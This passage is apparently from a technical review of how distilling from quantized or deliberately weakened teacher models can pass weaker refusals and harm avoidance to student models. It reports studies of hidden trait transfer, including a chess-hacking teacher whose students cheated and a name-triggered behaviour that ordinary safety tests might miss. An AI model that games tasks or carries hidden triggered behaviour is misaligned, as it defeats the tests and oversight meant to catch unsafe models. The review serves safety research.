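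They conclude that Llama-2 students stay safe below a threshold, and argue that the mild settings must have produced enough signal because Qwen2.5 students changed at the same settings. But at the two mildest settings the Qwen students changed by only 1 and 6 points, and both changes could be due to chance. The moderate setting is better evidence that the models differ, because the Qwen student was 19 points above its control and the Llama student only 3.

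The experiment does not show how the students learned to comply. The prompts were harmless, but König and colleagues discarded only repetitive or broken replies. A teacher with weakened refusals might drop warnings from ordinary advice or agree more eagerly, and a student could learn that from the visible text. At the strongest setting, 19 percent of the Llama teacher's outputs in the safety test were incoherent, which may have affected its student in other ways. The experiment also lacked a control teacher that was randomly altered by the same amount. Kaya's tests of artificial rounding errors showed how much that control matters, and König and colleagues list it as future work.

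The experiment quantized only the students, using QLoRA, which kept their original weights in 4 bits during training. The control students were quantized the same way, so quantization cannot explain the gaps in the table. It could still change the size of the ratios, and full-precision students might take over more or less from their teachers.

### Harm avoidance across model families

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, found much larger transfer between different model families, but for another kind of safety behavior. They tested models on ManagerBench, where a model managing an operation has to choose between reaching its goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. Harm avoidance is the share of scenarios in which the model avoids the risk.

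Tang and Yen trained two altered versions of Qwen3-32B on 22 short scenarios, one to accept harm and the other to avoid it. The harm-accepting teacher avoided harm in 24.9 percent of the test scenarios, the original in 50.6 percent and the harm-avoiding teacher in 56.3 percent. They did the same with Mistral-Small-3.2-24B. All the teachers then answered science and reasoning questions, and they kept only the questions that every version had answered correctly. The students' training data contained no harmful requests or refusals.

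The table gives the students' harm avoidance, in percent. The gap is the difference between students of the two altered teachers, in points.

| Teacher | Student | Harm-accepting teacher | Original teacher | Harm-avoiding teacher | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0 | 45.6 | 58.7 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Granite-4.1-8B | 28.0 | 44.7 | 51.5 | 23.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ministral-8B | 18.9 | 25.1 | 34.2 | 15.2 |
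| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Qwen2.5-7B | 30.8 | 26.6 | 44.3 | 13.5 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Granite-4.1-8B | 30.3 | 31.0 | 30.7 | 0.3 |
| Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | Ministral-8B | 10.4 | 11.3 | 16.4 | 6.0 |

The Qwen3 teachers shifted all three students in the expected direction, including two from other companies. The Mistral teachers had a weaker effect and barely influenced Granite, and Tang and Yen did not find out why.

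Comparing the harm-accepting teacher with the original is more useful for judging the effect of a weakened teacher. The harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher was 25.7 points below the original, and its students were 14.5, 16.6 and 6.1 points below the original's students, giving transfer ratios of about 0.57, 0.65 and 0.24. These ratios are as high as any that König and colleagues measured, but they are for transfer across model families.

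These losses would be easy to miss without a matched control. Granite avoided harm in only 24.1 percent of scenarios before distillation and in 28.0 percent after learning from the harm-accepting teacher. A developer comparing only those two scores would have seen a small improvement, even though Granite scored 16.6 points lower than it would have with the original teacher.

Tang and Yen retrained the Qwen2.5-7B and Granite students with two other random seeds, which changed the order of the data and the starting values of the trained weights. The gaps were 18.7 and 23.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 18.6 and 16.7 for Granite. The headline figures of 27.7 and 23.5 were each the largest of three runs, but every run showed a clear gap in the same direction. Changing only the seed sometimes shifted a student's harm avoidance by 4 to 9 points.

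The disposition also passed to students through on-policy distillation, where the student writes the text and the teacher only scores it. Qwen2.5-7B avoided harm in 28.4 percent of scenarios after training with the harm-accepting teacher, and in 35.8 percent after training with the harm-avoiding one. For Granite the figures were 33.4 and 42.5 percent. These gaps are statistically significant, though only about a third as large as with teacher-written answers. Because this setup produces no teacher-written text to inspect or filter, a developer can only check the teacher itself.

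The source of the training data, however, made no consistent difference to how often students complied with harmful requests on two tests, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. This is very weak evidence about whether refusal can transfer, because the teachers barely differed. The harm-accepting Qwen3 teacher complied with 5.5 percent of HarmBench requests and the harm-avoiding one with 5.0 percent.

### Divergence tokens

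Two versions of a teacher write mostly the same text. A position where they would produce different next tokens after the same preceding text is called a divergence token. For example, after "To find the speed, we", one version might continue with "divide" and the other with "first". A quantized teacher and its original also have divergence tokens, wherever rounding changes the most probable token.

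Schrodi and colleagues (2026) traced hidden transfer to divergence tokens. According to the summary in *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), hiding these tokens from the student during training removed most of the effect in their experiments with numbers. Zur and colleagues had earlier proposed that certain numbers were tied to certain animals, so that raising the probability of "087" would also raise that of "owl". Schrodi and colleagues weakened this explanation by showing that students still acquired the animal preference when such linked tokens were removed from training.

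Tang and Yen tested the same idea on ordinary reasoning text. About 2 percent of the tokens in each altered teacher's answers were divergence tokens, many of them everyday words. "How" was a divergence token in 35 percent of its appearances in the harm-accepting teacher's answers, but never in the harm-avoiding teacher's. Tang and Yen trained new students that saw the full answers but did not learn from the divergence tokens, and others that did not learn from an equal number of random tokens.

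| Student | Gap with no positions skipped | Random positions skipped | Divergence tokens skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 27.7 | 27.1 | 19.6 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 23.5 | 26.1 | 9.5 |

Skipping the divergence tokens removed 59 percent of Granite's gap and 29 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's, with no significant loss of accuracy on science questions. The Granite result is more convincing, because Qwen2.5-7B's remaining gap of 19.6 points lies within the range produced by changing the seed alone. A significant gap remained in both students, so the signal must also exist elsewhere in the text. The signal also persisted when another model rewrote the answers.

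The words at these positions suggest one reason to be careful about applying the result to quantization. "Hold" and "outcome" were typical divergence tokens for the harm-avoiding teacher, and "spread" was typical for the harm-accepting one. All three words occur in the scenarios used to train those teachers, such as a sentence about holding a change until the risk of injury is gone. Some of what the students learned may therefore have been wording from the teachers' training text. Rounding doesn't train a teacher on any such text, so a quantized teacher's divergence tokens might carry less information about safety.

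*Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) used a different method to estimate which training tokens influence a student most. For most animals, the influential tokens were largely divergence tokens, and training on the influential tokens that were not divergence tokens did not produce the effect. But divergence tokens worked less well for OLMo, an open research model.

Sometimes much of the signal is in how often each number appears, which is much simpler than a choice at a particular position. Tang, Anand and Paulo counted how often a biased teacher began its lists with each number, then built artificial lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. These lists kept 40 to 92 percent of the transfer in three versions of Pythia, but only 5 to 36 percent in four OLMo models.

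### One direction in the model's activity

Divergence tokens show where the signal is but not how it turns into a preference for owls or a tolerance for harm. Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose that the student learns a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that shifts a model's internal activity in one direction. They compute the teacher's vector by averaging its activity with the owl prompt and subtracting the average with a neutral prompt:

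v(teacher) = average activity with the trait prompt − average activity with a neutral prompt.

The student's vector is the average change in its activity caused by training, measured with a neutral prompt before and after. If the account is right, the two vectors should point in the same direction.

The students' changes aligned with the teacher's vector, and the alignment grew during training, while a student trained on neutral numbers showed almost none. When Blank and colleagues removed the vector from the teacher's activity while it wrote the numbers, but left its prompt in place, students trained on those numbers acquired almost no preference. In students that had acquired one, undoing the change along the student's own vector after training removed more than half of the preference. Vectors produced some traits better than others, and the traits they could not produce, such as a love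 of giraffes in Qwen2.5-7B, did not pass to students.

This would explain why transfer usually needs a shared base model. Adding an owl vector recognizably changes a model's answers about animals, but it also shifts the model's choice of numbers in ways specific to that model. A student with the same weights can best reproduce those shifts by adopting the same vector, which also gives it the preference for owls. In a different model, the shifts don't correspond to that vector.

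The idea might apply to rounding. If rounding shifts a model's activity by roughly the same amount on every request, as in the earlier example of a refusal threshold, a student of the same model could learn that shift from harmless text. Nobody has tested this, and Kaya's measurements count against such a simple explanation because movement along the refusal direction did not predict which builds became more compliant.

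Other experiments suggest that a single vector is only part of the explanation. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to predict the outputs of a small random neural network, an arbitrary skill that no prompt could produce. A student acquired part of the skill from the teacher's replies to unrelated requests. A steering vector tuned directly for the task matched the student on familiar inputs, but on inputs between the values used in training, it explained only 11 percent of the variation in the outputs, compared with 29 percent for the student.

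*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) also found that transfer depends on how the teacher got its trait. Students of teachers altered with a steering vector imitated the vector, while students of prompted teachers did not, which is hard to reconcile with Blank and colleagues' results for prompted teachers. The paper also reports that random noise in the weights of both teacher and student increased transfer, which is more directly relevant to rounding.

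### An artifact of cheap training?

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect depends on a particular way of training the student. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, is a cheap alternative to training all of a model's weights. It leaves each original weight matrix W₀ fixed and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, B and A:

W = W₀ + (α/r)BA.

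The number r, called the rank, limits how complicated the change can be, and α sets its strength.

In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, transfer was weak at very low ranks and at high ranks, and stronger in between. The preference for cats transferred best at rank 8 and the preference for eagles at rank 64. Training all the weights eliminated transfer. Blank and colleagues likewise found no transfer with full training in three models of 7 to 8 billion weights. If this held generally, developers who train all of a student's weights would face little risk from hidden signals.

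Later work undermines part of the argument. Nief and colleagues used the same learning rate (the size of each training step) at every rank. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reproduced their curve, then chose the best learning rate for each rank. The rise and fall disappeared, and the lowest ranks transferred most strongly. *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026) cites a similar finding by Feng, who also used more training data.

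Transfer still fell steadily as the rank increased, which is consistent with LoRA strengthening the effect. But the effect doesn't require LoRA, because Tang and colleagues produced it by training all the weights of Pythia-160M. They used the simplest training algorithm, which Blank and colleagues had thought could not produce the effect in language models. Pythia-160M is very small, and there is less evidence of transfer under full training in the larger models that developers use. Developers who train students with LoRA, as many with small budgets do, have more reason for concern.

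Nief and colleagues also found that the student's preference depended on the system prompt, and no one has overturned that result. Students that learned from a teacher with a preference for wolves under Qwen's default system prompt mentioned wolves in up to 50.4 percent of their answers when tested with the same prompt. With an empty prompt, they did so in about 13 percent, compared with 8.9 percent for the original model. Switching off the student's LoRA changes at just the word "Qwen" in the prompt removed most of the effect. A safety test with a different system prompt from the one used in training could therefore miss an inherited weakness.

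### Sampled text and full probabilities

How much the student takes over also depends on whether it learns from the teacher's text or the teacher's token probabilities. In Dubiński and colleagues' test with the random neural network, a student trained on the probabilities of the teacher's 32 most likely tokens explained 38 percent of the variation in the network's outputs. A student trained on the sampled text explained none of it, although it learned the correct answer format.

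Students can also pick up complicated behavior from sampled text, but they need far more data than when they learn from token probabilities. Dubiński and colleagues trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a woman's name, then trained students on its number lists, which contained neither names nor French. Students trained with token probabilities on 90,000 lists answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with a woman's name and on none of the others. With sampled numbers, the best result was 17.0 percent, from a student trained on 4.5 million lists, 50 times as many. Distillation can thus pass on behavior that appears only under certain conditions, and an ordinary safety test might never trigger it.

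The same method passed on a tendency to cheat. One teacher was altered to hack a chess program instead of playing fairly. It wrote 100,000 lists of numbers, and students were trained to match its token probabilities on them. The students later hacked or tried to hack the program in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. Students of teachers altered by the same amount in random directions did not cheat more than the original model.

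Training a student to match the teacher's token probabilities softens the effect of rounding when it changes which of two nearly tied tokens the teacher ranks first. But it also exposes the student to small changes in the probability of every token, including those the teacher almost never writes, so the student needs much less data to learn a hidden pattern.

Tang, Anand and Paulo found that a teacher's favorite animal can transfer to its student through on-policy distillation in Pythia-160M, even when the student's text never mentions the animal. A few hundred distinct texts, each used several times, gave about 90 percent of the transfer that 20,000 texts gave. The student learned partly from the animal's name itself, because the teacher gave it a higher probability than usual. When the researchers excluded animal names from the comparison between teacher and student, transfer fell sharply,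 though not to zero. A teacher with weakened refusals might similarly give "Sure" slightly too much probability in harmless conversations, where people are unlikely to look for a safety problem.

A teacher with a stronger trait did not always produce a student with a stronger trait. Tang, Anand and Paulo trained teachers to like bears, using made-up documents written by a 4-bit AWQ build of Qwen3-32B. When the statements about bears came at the start of each document instead of the end, the teacher liked bears about as much but passed on much less of the preference. Writing the statements in the first person strengthened the teacher's preference but weakened its student's. Two quantized teachers whose refusals fell by the same amount could likewise have students that differ in safety, so a developer cannot calculate how much safety a student loses by auditing only its teacher.

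## Safety losses when the teacher is not quantized

A student can become less safe even when its teacher refuses harmful requests well and has not been quantized or weakened. Further training may make the student forget refusals it had learned. The student may also imitate the teacher's barely safe replies and produce slightly less safe ones. The training conversations may have a different format from the ones in which the student learned to refuse. These losses can exceed most of the changes that audits have found in quantized models, so any losses from a quantized teacher have to be compared with them.

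### Training on a safe teacher's refusals

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to make three open models safer. Their teacher was o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that gave unsafe replies to 3.1 percent of the MultiJail test prompts, fewer than any of the students. It runs only on OpenAI's servers, so outsiders cannot check the precision of its weights. o1-mini answered 28,190 harmful or sensitive prompts in ten languages, and each student trained on the replies with LoRA.

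The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on MultiJail and the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a school mathematics test. "Simple" students trained only on short, direct refusals.

| Student | Attacks, original | Attacks, all replies | Attacks, simple | Math, original | Math, all replies | Math, simple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 12.5 | 13.9 | 5.9 | 70.4 | 62.6 | 61.5 |
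| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0 | 21.6 | 12.0 | 60.6 | 53.0 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.0 | 92.1 | 87.5 | 87.7 |

Training on all the replies raised the attack success rate in every student, by up to 16.6 points. Repeated runs confirmed the increase for Gemma and Qwen, whose rates averaged 19.7 and 8.6 percent. Llama's rate ranged from 11.7 to 13.9 percent across four runs, compared with 12.5 percent for the original model, so its rise could be due to chance.

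Some of Qwen's rise in unsafe replies came from the model making sense more often after training, rather than from lost refusals. Before training, it gave unusable replies to 87 percent of the Swahili prompts.

The loss also occurred in larger students and without LoRA. Three students with 12 to 14 billion weights became less safe, by 0.9 to 8.4 points. Training all of Gemma-2-2B's weights gave a rate of 19.8 percent, close to the LoRA result.

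Zhang and colleagues consider forgetting the most important cause, but their filtering experiment better supports imitation. A judge model classed 57 percent of o1-mini's replies as simple refusals and 33 percent as borderline, meaning safe replies that discuss the dangerous subject in some detail. When asked whether Hitler had any good ideas, for example, o1-mini replied that any apparent benefits could not be separated from his regime's crimes. The Gemma student also condemned him, but then listed his ideas, including anti-Semitism.

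Students trained only on the simple refusals lost about as much mathematical ability as the others, so they had forgotten about as much in general. But the Llama and Qwen students became safer than the original models, and Gemma's safety loss shrank by more than half. General forgetting therefore cannot explain most of the difference in safety, though it may explain some of Gemma's remaining 7-point loss.

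The filter also removed the 10 percent of replies that the judge classed as neither simple nor borderline. These could include compliance, so deleting them might explain part of the improvement. Because the filter removed 43 percent of the data in all, a control student trained on a random sample the size of the filtered set would have helped. Less training is an unlikely explanation, though, because the students had similar safety losses after one pass through the full set, which involves fewer examples than two passes through the filtered set.

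Quantization could make a teacher's students less safe by changing the style of its refusals. If the quantized teacher explained more and refused less bluntly, its students could become less safe even if its own attack success rate stayed the same.

### Harmless data and the chat template

Distillation can make a student refuse fewer harmful requests even when its training data contains none. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled three larger chat models into smaller ones from the same families. They trained the students on 11,435 harmless instructions with reference answers from Dolly, a public dataset. The training objective gave equal weight to reproducing the reference answer and matching the teacher's token probabilities.

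One set of students trained with the model's usual chat template, and another with a plain layout that lacked the template's special markers. All were tested in the chat template, as users would normally encounter them. The table shows attack success rates in percent on two sets of harmful requests. It includes students that trained on the reference answers in the chat template without a teacher.

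| Student and test | Original | No teacher, chat | Distilled, chat | Distilled, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 28.7 | 30.9 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, HarmBench | 12.2 | 22.5 | 39.8 | 29.8 |
| Gemma-2-2B, SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 53.2 | 51.4 | 19.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B, HarmBench | 11.6 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 14.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 41.7 | 41.0 | 34.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 17.7 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 17.8 |

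Distillation in the chat template raised the rate for every student on these two tests and two others. The largest rise was 35 points, for Gemma on SORRY-Bench. But Gemma did just as badly on that test when trained without a teacher, and so did Qwen on both tests, so the harmless training data account for all of the loss in those cases.

Llama on HarmBench is the main exception, where the rate was 17 points higher after distillation than after training without a teacher. That result is less dependable than the others. When Budathoki and colleagues changed the formula for comparing teacher and student probabilities, the rate fell from 39.8 to about 26.5 percent in the chat template and from 29.8 to about 12.5 percent in the plain layout.

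The training data contained no refusals to imitate, which supports forgetting as the explanation for the safety loss. The forgetting seems to depend on the format. Students trained in the plain layout looked safe partly because the tests used a different layout. When tested in the plain layout, the original Gemma complied with 19.9 percent of SORRY-Bench requests, while its plain-trained student complied with 41.0 percent. Plain-trained Qwen's compliance rose from 44.9 to 57.7 percent, a larger increase than chat-trained Qwen's. Training in the plain layout therefore moved much of the safety loss to conversations that the standard test doesn't cover.

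The models' internal activity shows a similar pattern. The refusal direction of chat-trained students had a cosine similarity of only 0.53 to 0.75 with the original model's when measured in the chat template, compared with at least 0.97 for plain-trained students. In Kadadekar's audit, quantization left this direction almost unchanged.

Budathoki and colleagues conclude that the student's template is the main cause, but their results for Gemma suggest that the combination of student and teacher templates matters more. The student's SORRY-Bench rate was 18.3 percent when only the student used the chat template, 16.9 percent when only the teacher did, and 51.4 percent when both did. The 18.3 percent is surprisingly low, because training on the same reference answers in the chat template without a teacher gave 53.2 percent. Matching a teacher that saw the plain layout may have kept the student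 close to its original behavior, but the experiment doesn't test this.

The teachers may also have been less safe than they appear, because one of the paper's tables lists them as fine-tuned. In a separate test, fine-tuning the 9-billion-parameter Gemma in the chat template raised its SORRY-Bench rate from 12.1 to 46.4 percent. If the teachers were fine-tuned this way before distillation, some students learned from a teacher whose safety behavior was already weakened.

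### Safer teachers, less safe students

A safer teacher doesn't necessarily produce a safer student. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) paired seven reasoning teachers (1.5 to 70 billion weights) with six students (0.5 to 14 billion). They used deliberative alignment, in which the teacher receives written safety rules and reasons about them before it replies. The prompts came from a set of about 41,000, both harmful and harmless. After removing harmful replies with a safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, they trained the students with LoRA on the remaining reasoning and answers, without showing them the rules.

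The table shows attack success rates for three of the students on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests. The R1-Distill teachers are open models that DeepSeek distilled from its larger reasoning model, R1.

| Teacher | Llama-3.2-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original student) | 24.9 | 25.8 | 29.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 12.7 | 15.9 | 13.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 19.1 | 15.9 | 22.0 |
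| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 8.9 | 12.7 | 22.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 35.1 | 13.7 | 13.4 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 28.1 | 12.1 | 23.3 |
| QwQ-32B | 20.4 | 57.5 | 41.2 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 45.0 | 14.0 | 24.9 |

Students were safer after distillation than before it in 29 of the 35 combinations for which the paper gives the original student's rate. Distillation therefore doesn't always weaken refusals, and is less likely to when the data include carefully reasoned ones.

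Larger teachers wrote fewer harmful replies to the training prompts, but their students were not consistently safer. Llama-3.2-1B complied with 8.9 percent of 313 harmful requests after learning from the 8-billion-parameter teacher and 45.0 percent after learning from the 70-billion-parameter one. Two larger test sets show the same gap, so the small size of the first set does not explain it.

General forgetting doesn't explain that gap in refusals. The 70-billion-parameter teacher's student solved 35.1 percent of the GSM8K problems, slightly more than the 31.8 percent solved by the student that refused far more often. Forgetting or failed training is a more plausible explanation for QwQ-32B, whose Qwen2.5-1.5B student solved only 5.7 percent, while the other teachers' Qwen2.5-1.5B students solved 20 to 46 percent.

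Pathmanathan and Huang attribute unsafe replies to behavior the student kept from before distillation. A distilled student's token probabilities and internal activity tended to be closer to the original student's when it gave an unsafe reply than when it gave a safe one. This suggests that the student had learned the teacher's reasoning incompletely, perhaps because the two models were poorly matched. But retained behavior alone cannot explain why the student of the 70-billion-parameter teacher complied almost twice as often as the original Llama.

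Further training can reverse the ranking of teachers by their students' safety. After reinforcement learning with Llama Guard 3 as the reward, the 8-billion-parameter teacher's Llama student rose from 8.9 to 28.1 percent on StrongREJECT, while the 32-billion-parameter teacher's student fell from 28.1 to 14.0 percent. The same classifier was used to filter the data, supply the reward and score the tests, so any systematic errors it makes would affect all three.

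*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) reports that R1-Distill-Llama-8B's decision to refuse depends heavily on its opening sentence, while gpt-oss-20b's develops more gradually as it reasons. The paper suggests that distilled models may produce text that looks like deliberation but doesn't fully work as deliberation. *ThinkSafe* (2026) trained models on safety data written by a model of similar size from another family. Safety sometimes improved, but reasoning always got worse, which supports the view that a mismatch between teacher and student reduces ability rather than refusals.

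Other safety behaviors can also change differently within the same student, so that one worsens while another improves. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning teacher refused 32.0 percent of harmless moral questions, compared with 0.5 percent for ordinary instruction-tuned models. But they leaked private information less often, and in one group of attacks the rate fell from 96.5 to 49.7 percent.

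### The matched control student

An unsafe student of a quantized teacher is therefore no evidence against quantization by itself. Let A₀ be the original student's attack success rate, A_F its rate after learning from the full-precision teacher, and A_Q its rate after learning from the quantized copy. Then

A_Q − A₀ = (A_F − A₀) + (A_Q − A_F).

The first term on the right is the effect of distillation, and only the second is the effect of quantizing the teacher. Measuring the second term requires a matched control student trained the same way on the full-precision teacher's output.

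Gemma-2-2B students of the unquantized o1-mini averaged 19.7 percent on MultiJail, compared with 5.0 percent for the original Gemma. If a student of a quantized o1-mini reached 22 percent, only 2.3 points of the 17-point loss would be left for quantization to explain, and even those could be chance. The standard deviation between Zhang and colleagues' Gemma runs was 1.1 points, so two single runs would have to differ by about 3 points to be convincing. With five runs for each teacher, a difference of about 1.6 points would be enough.

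Leaving out the control can also hide a loss, as with the Granite student that seemed slightly safer after learning from a harm-accepting teacher.

The two teachers also need the same chat template, which can change when the inference program does. When the Gemma student used the chat template, switching only the teacher's format from plain to chat raised the student's SORRY-Bench rate from 18.3 to 51.4 percent. If the format changed by accident, it could hide any effect of quantization.

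Even a comparison between two well-matched students can be misleading if each is trained only once. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, students of an unsafe teacher showed the unsafe habit 20 percentage points more often than a control trained on data in the same format, but the results varied widely between training seeds.

Researchers must also decide how to filter the teachers' replies. In their experiment with deliberately weakened teachers, König and colleagues kept a prompt only if both the original and the altered teacher gave a usable reply. Both students therefore get the same prompts, so any difference between them must come from the replies. With a quantized teacher, however, this method would hide any harm caused by a safety filter that leaves the student with fewer refusals to learn from. To measure that harm, researchers would have to filter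 each teacher's replies separately, as a developer would.

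## Training runs that used quantized teachers

Researchers have trained students on the output of quantized teachers, but no published experiment appears to compare how safe those students are with how safe students are when taught by the same teacher at full precision. The closest runs tested math performance or text similarity. Most did not include a full-precision teacher for comparison, and the one claim that a quantized teacher did worse is not supported by a reported score.

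More evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers often use a low-precision copy of a model to generate the text that the full-precision model then trains on. Some of these studies do compare the finished models, and some of the losses are large, but the main cause of those losses is absent from ordinary distillation.

### A teacher chosen for its perplexity

In *Enhancing Knowledge Distillation for LLMs with Response-Priming Prompting*, Goyal, Khan and colleagues (2024) taught Llama 3.1 8B to solve school mathematics problems, using Llama 3.1 405B quantized to an average of 6 bits per weight as the teacher. At 16 bits, the teacher's weights would take up about 810 GB, more than the 640 GB of memory on a machine with eight 80 GB GPUs. At 6 bits, they take up about 304 GB. To justify the quantization, they cited an earlier test in which the 6-bit copy had the same perplexity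 as the original on texts of up to 100,000 tokens.

Perplexity depends only on the probability a model gives to the token that comes next, and Kaya's experiments suggest that perplexity can stay almost the same while refusals change. The student in this run also learned from the teacher's scores for all the other tokens. Before comparing teacher and student, the training software divided both models' scores by a temperature of 5.9, which makes unlikely tokens count for more. If the teacher scores one token 6 points above another, the first is normally about 400 times as probable, but less than 3 times as probable after the division. Rounding errors in the scores of unlikely tokens can therefore reach the student without changing the teacher's text, and a perplexity test would largely miss them.

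The best student learned from a teacher that had been told its answers would train smaller models. It solved 55 percent more problems than a student distilled without that prompt, and nearly five times as many as the undistilled model. The undistilled model therefore solved at most about a fifth of the problems, whereas Zhang and colleagues measured 70.4 percent for the older Llama-3-8B on the same test. Goyal and colleagues note that the undistilled model often skipped the reasoning and gave only a final answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning to write out the steps.

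The 6-bit teacher clearly taught something useful. But every distilled student had the same 6-bit teacher, so the experiment can't show whether the unquantized original would have taught more. The experiment also didn't test refusals.

### Verma's 4-bit teacher

Verma makes the only direct claim that a quantized teacher was worse than its original. Verma reports that a teacher quantized with AWQ lowered the quality of on-policy distillation to "tier-4", which the book defines only as "measurably degraded on our accounting", and gives no score or number of runs. Verma treats the label as a reason to check a quantized teacher before using it, but doesn't rule such teachers out.

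In the one small distillation run for which the book gives a score, a 14-billion-parameter student solved 90.5 percent of 200 GSM8K problems after training, two more problems than the 89.5 percent it solved before. Verma regards the run as proof that the software works, since the student could already solve nearly all the problems. The book gives no score from a matching run with a teacher of different precision.

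Verma also reports that a bad AWQ teacher gives the student unstable scores during training, and that the KL divergence between the two models swings up and down for about the first 50 steps. Verma blames rounding noise and recommends rounding weights in groups of 128 instead of 64. That remedy is surprising, because sharing a step size among more weights usually produces larger errors. Rounding errors also stay the same throughout training, so they could cause the swings only in combination with changes in the student's text.

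Quantizing a teacher can reduce the number of GPUs needed for distillation. In Verma's planning figures, a run of about 22 hours fits on four GPUs with a 4-bit teacher of 32 billion weights, but needs eight with a 16-bit teacher.

### Copying a quantized model

*How Vulnerable Are Edge LLMs?* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines how easily an attacker could copy a quantized model that runs on a phone. The attacker sends the model prompts and trains a student on its replies, which is distillation without the owner's consent. The teacher was Qwen2.5-7B, and the main measure was BERTScore, the text-quality score used in Kadadekar's audit.

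Quantizing the teacher to 4 bits with GPTQ lowered its BERTScore from 84.51 to 84.27. The table shows the students' scores after training on 500 prompts.

| Prompts | 8-bit setting | 4-bit setting |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.08 | 80.03 |
| Chosen to cover more topics | 82.74 | 82.92 |

The choice of prompts mattered far more than the number of bits. However, Ding and colleagues generally quantized the students as well as the teacher, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the teacher's precision. It also includes no student of the full-precision teacher. BERTScore is also a poor measure of safety, as Kadadekar found. The result suggests that a 4-bit teacher can pass on the general content of its answers about as well as an 8-bit one, but the experiment didn't test refusals.

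### Low-precision copies that write training text

In reinforcement learning, a model writes replies, known as rollouts, and a program or another model scores them. Training then makes the high-scoring replies more likely. *Jet-RL* (Xi, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in tests, writing the replies took more than 70 percent of training time once the length limit exceeded 8,000 tokens.

Many developers therefore generate the replies with a copy of the model in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format, while keeping the model being trained in bf16. Xi and colleagues list four popular training frameworks that have adopted this practice: VeRL, SLIME, NeMo-RL and OpenRLHF.

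The training software treats the replies as the model's own, which is risky when a quantized copy wrote them. *AIS* (2026), a paper on correcting this mismatch, explains that rounding the weights and activations affects every step of the computation. The quantized copy therefore gives tokens different probabilities than the original does.

Xi and colleagues compared models trained entirely in bf16, models trained in bf16 on FP8 rollouts, and models that used FP8 for both training and rollouts. The table gives the average score on mathematics and science tests.

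| Model and training data | Reply limit (tokens) | bf16 for both | FP8 rollouts, bf16 training | FP8 for both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B, GSM8K and MATH | 8,000 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 8,000 | 56.9 | Did not converge | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 8,000 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 16,000 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 16,000 | 64.0 | Did not converge | 61.3 |
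| Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepMATH | 16,000 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

Combining FP8 rollouts with bf16 training lowered scores by 2.9 to 10.3 points, and two runs failed completely. When both rollouts and training used FP8, no model finished more than 3 points below its bf16 counterpart. The mismatch between the rollout and training copies of the model therefore did more damage than the rounding. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) cites other studies in which using FP8 throughout also reduced the mismatch and made training more stable.

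Xi and colleagues think that small differences accumulate over long replies, and that hard tasks make a model's token predictions less certain and therefore more sensitive to rounding. Length can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen2.5-7B failed at the shorter limit and converged at the longer one. Xi and colleagues report only one score per setting, so some of the variation may be chance.

### Correcting the mismatch

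A simple correction removes much of the problem in some models. Qiu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *FP8-RL*, a report from Nvidia, weighted each token by

w = π(token) / π_FP8(token),

where π is the probability from the model being trained and π_FP8 is the probability from the copy that wrote the reply. Suppose the trained model gives "Sure" a probability of 0.10 and the FP8 copy gives it 0.15. The copy writes the word too often, so each occurrence gets a weight of only 0.67. Qiu and colleagues capped the weights at 2 to keep rare tokens from dominating the training. A token with probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10 would need a weight of 3, so the cap would leave part of its mismatch uncorrected.

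With this correction, Qwen3-8B-Base did about as well on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, as it did with bf16 rollouts, but its accuracy was noticeably lower when the correction was left out. Xi and colleagues describe the version they tested as naive, so the lack of a correction may explain some of their larger losses.

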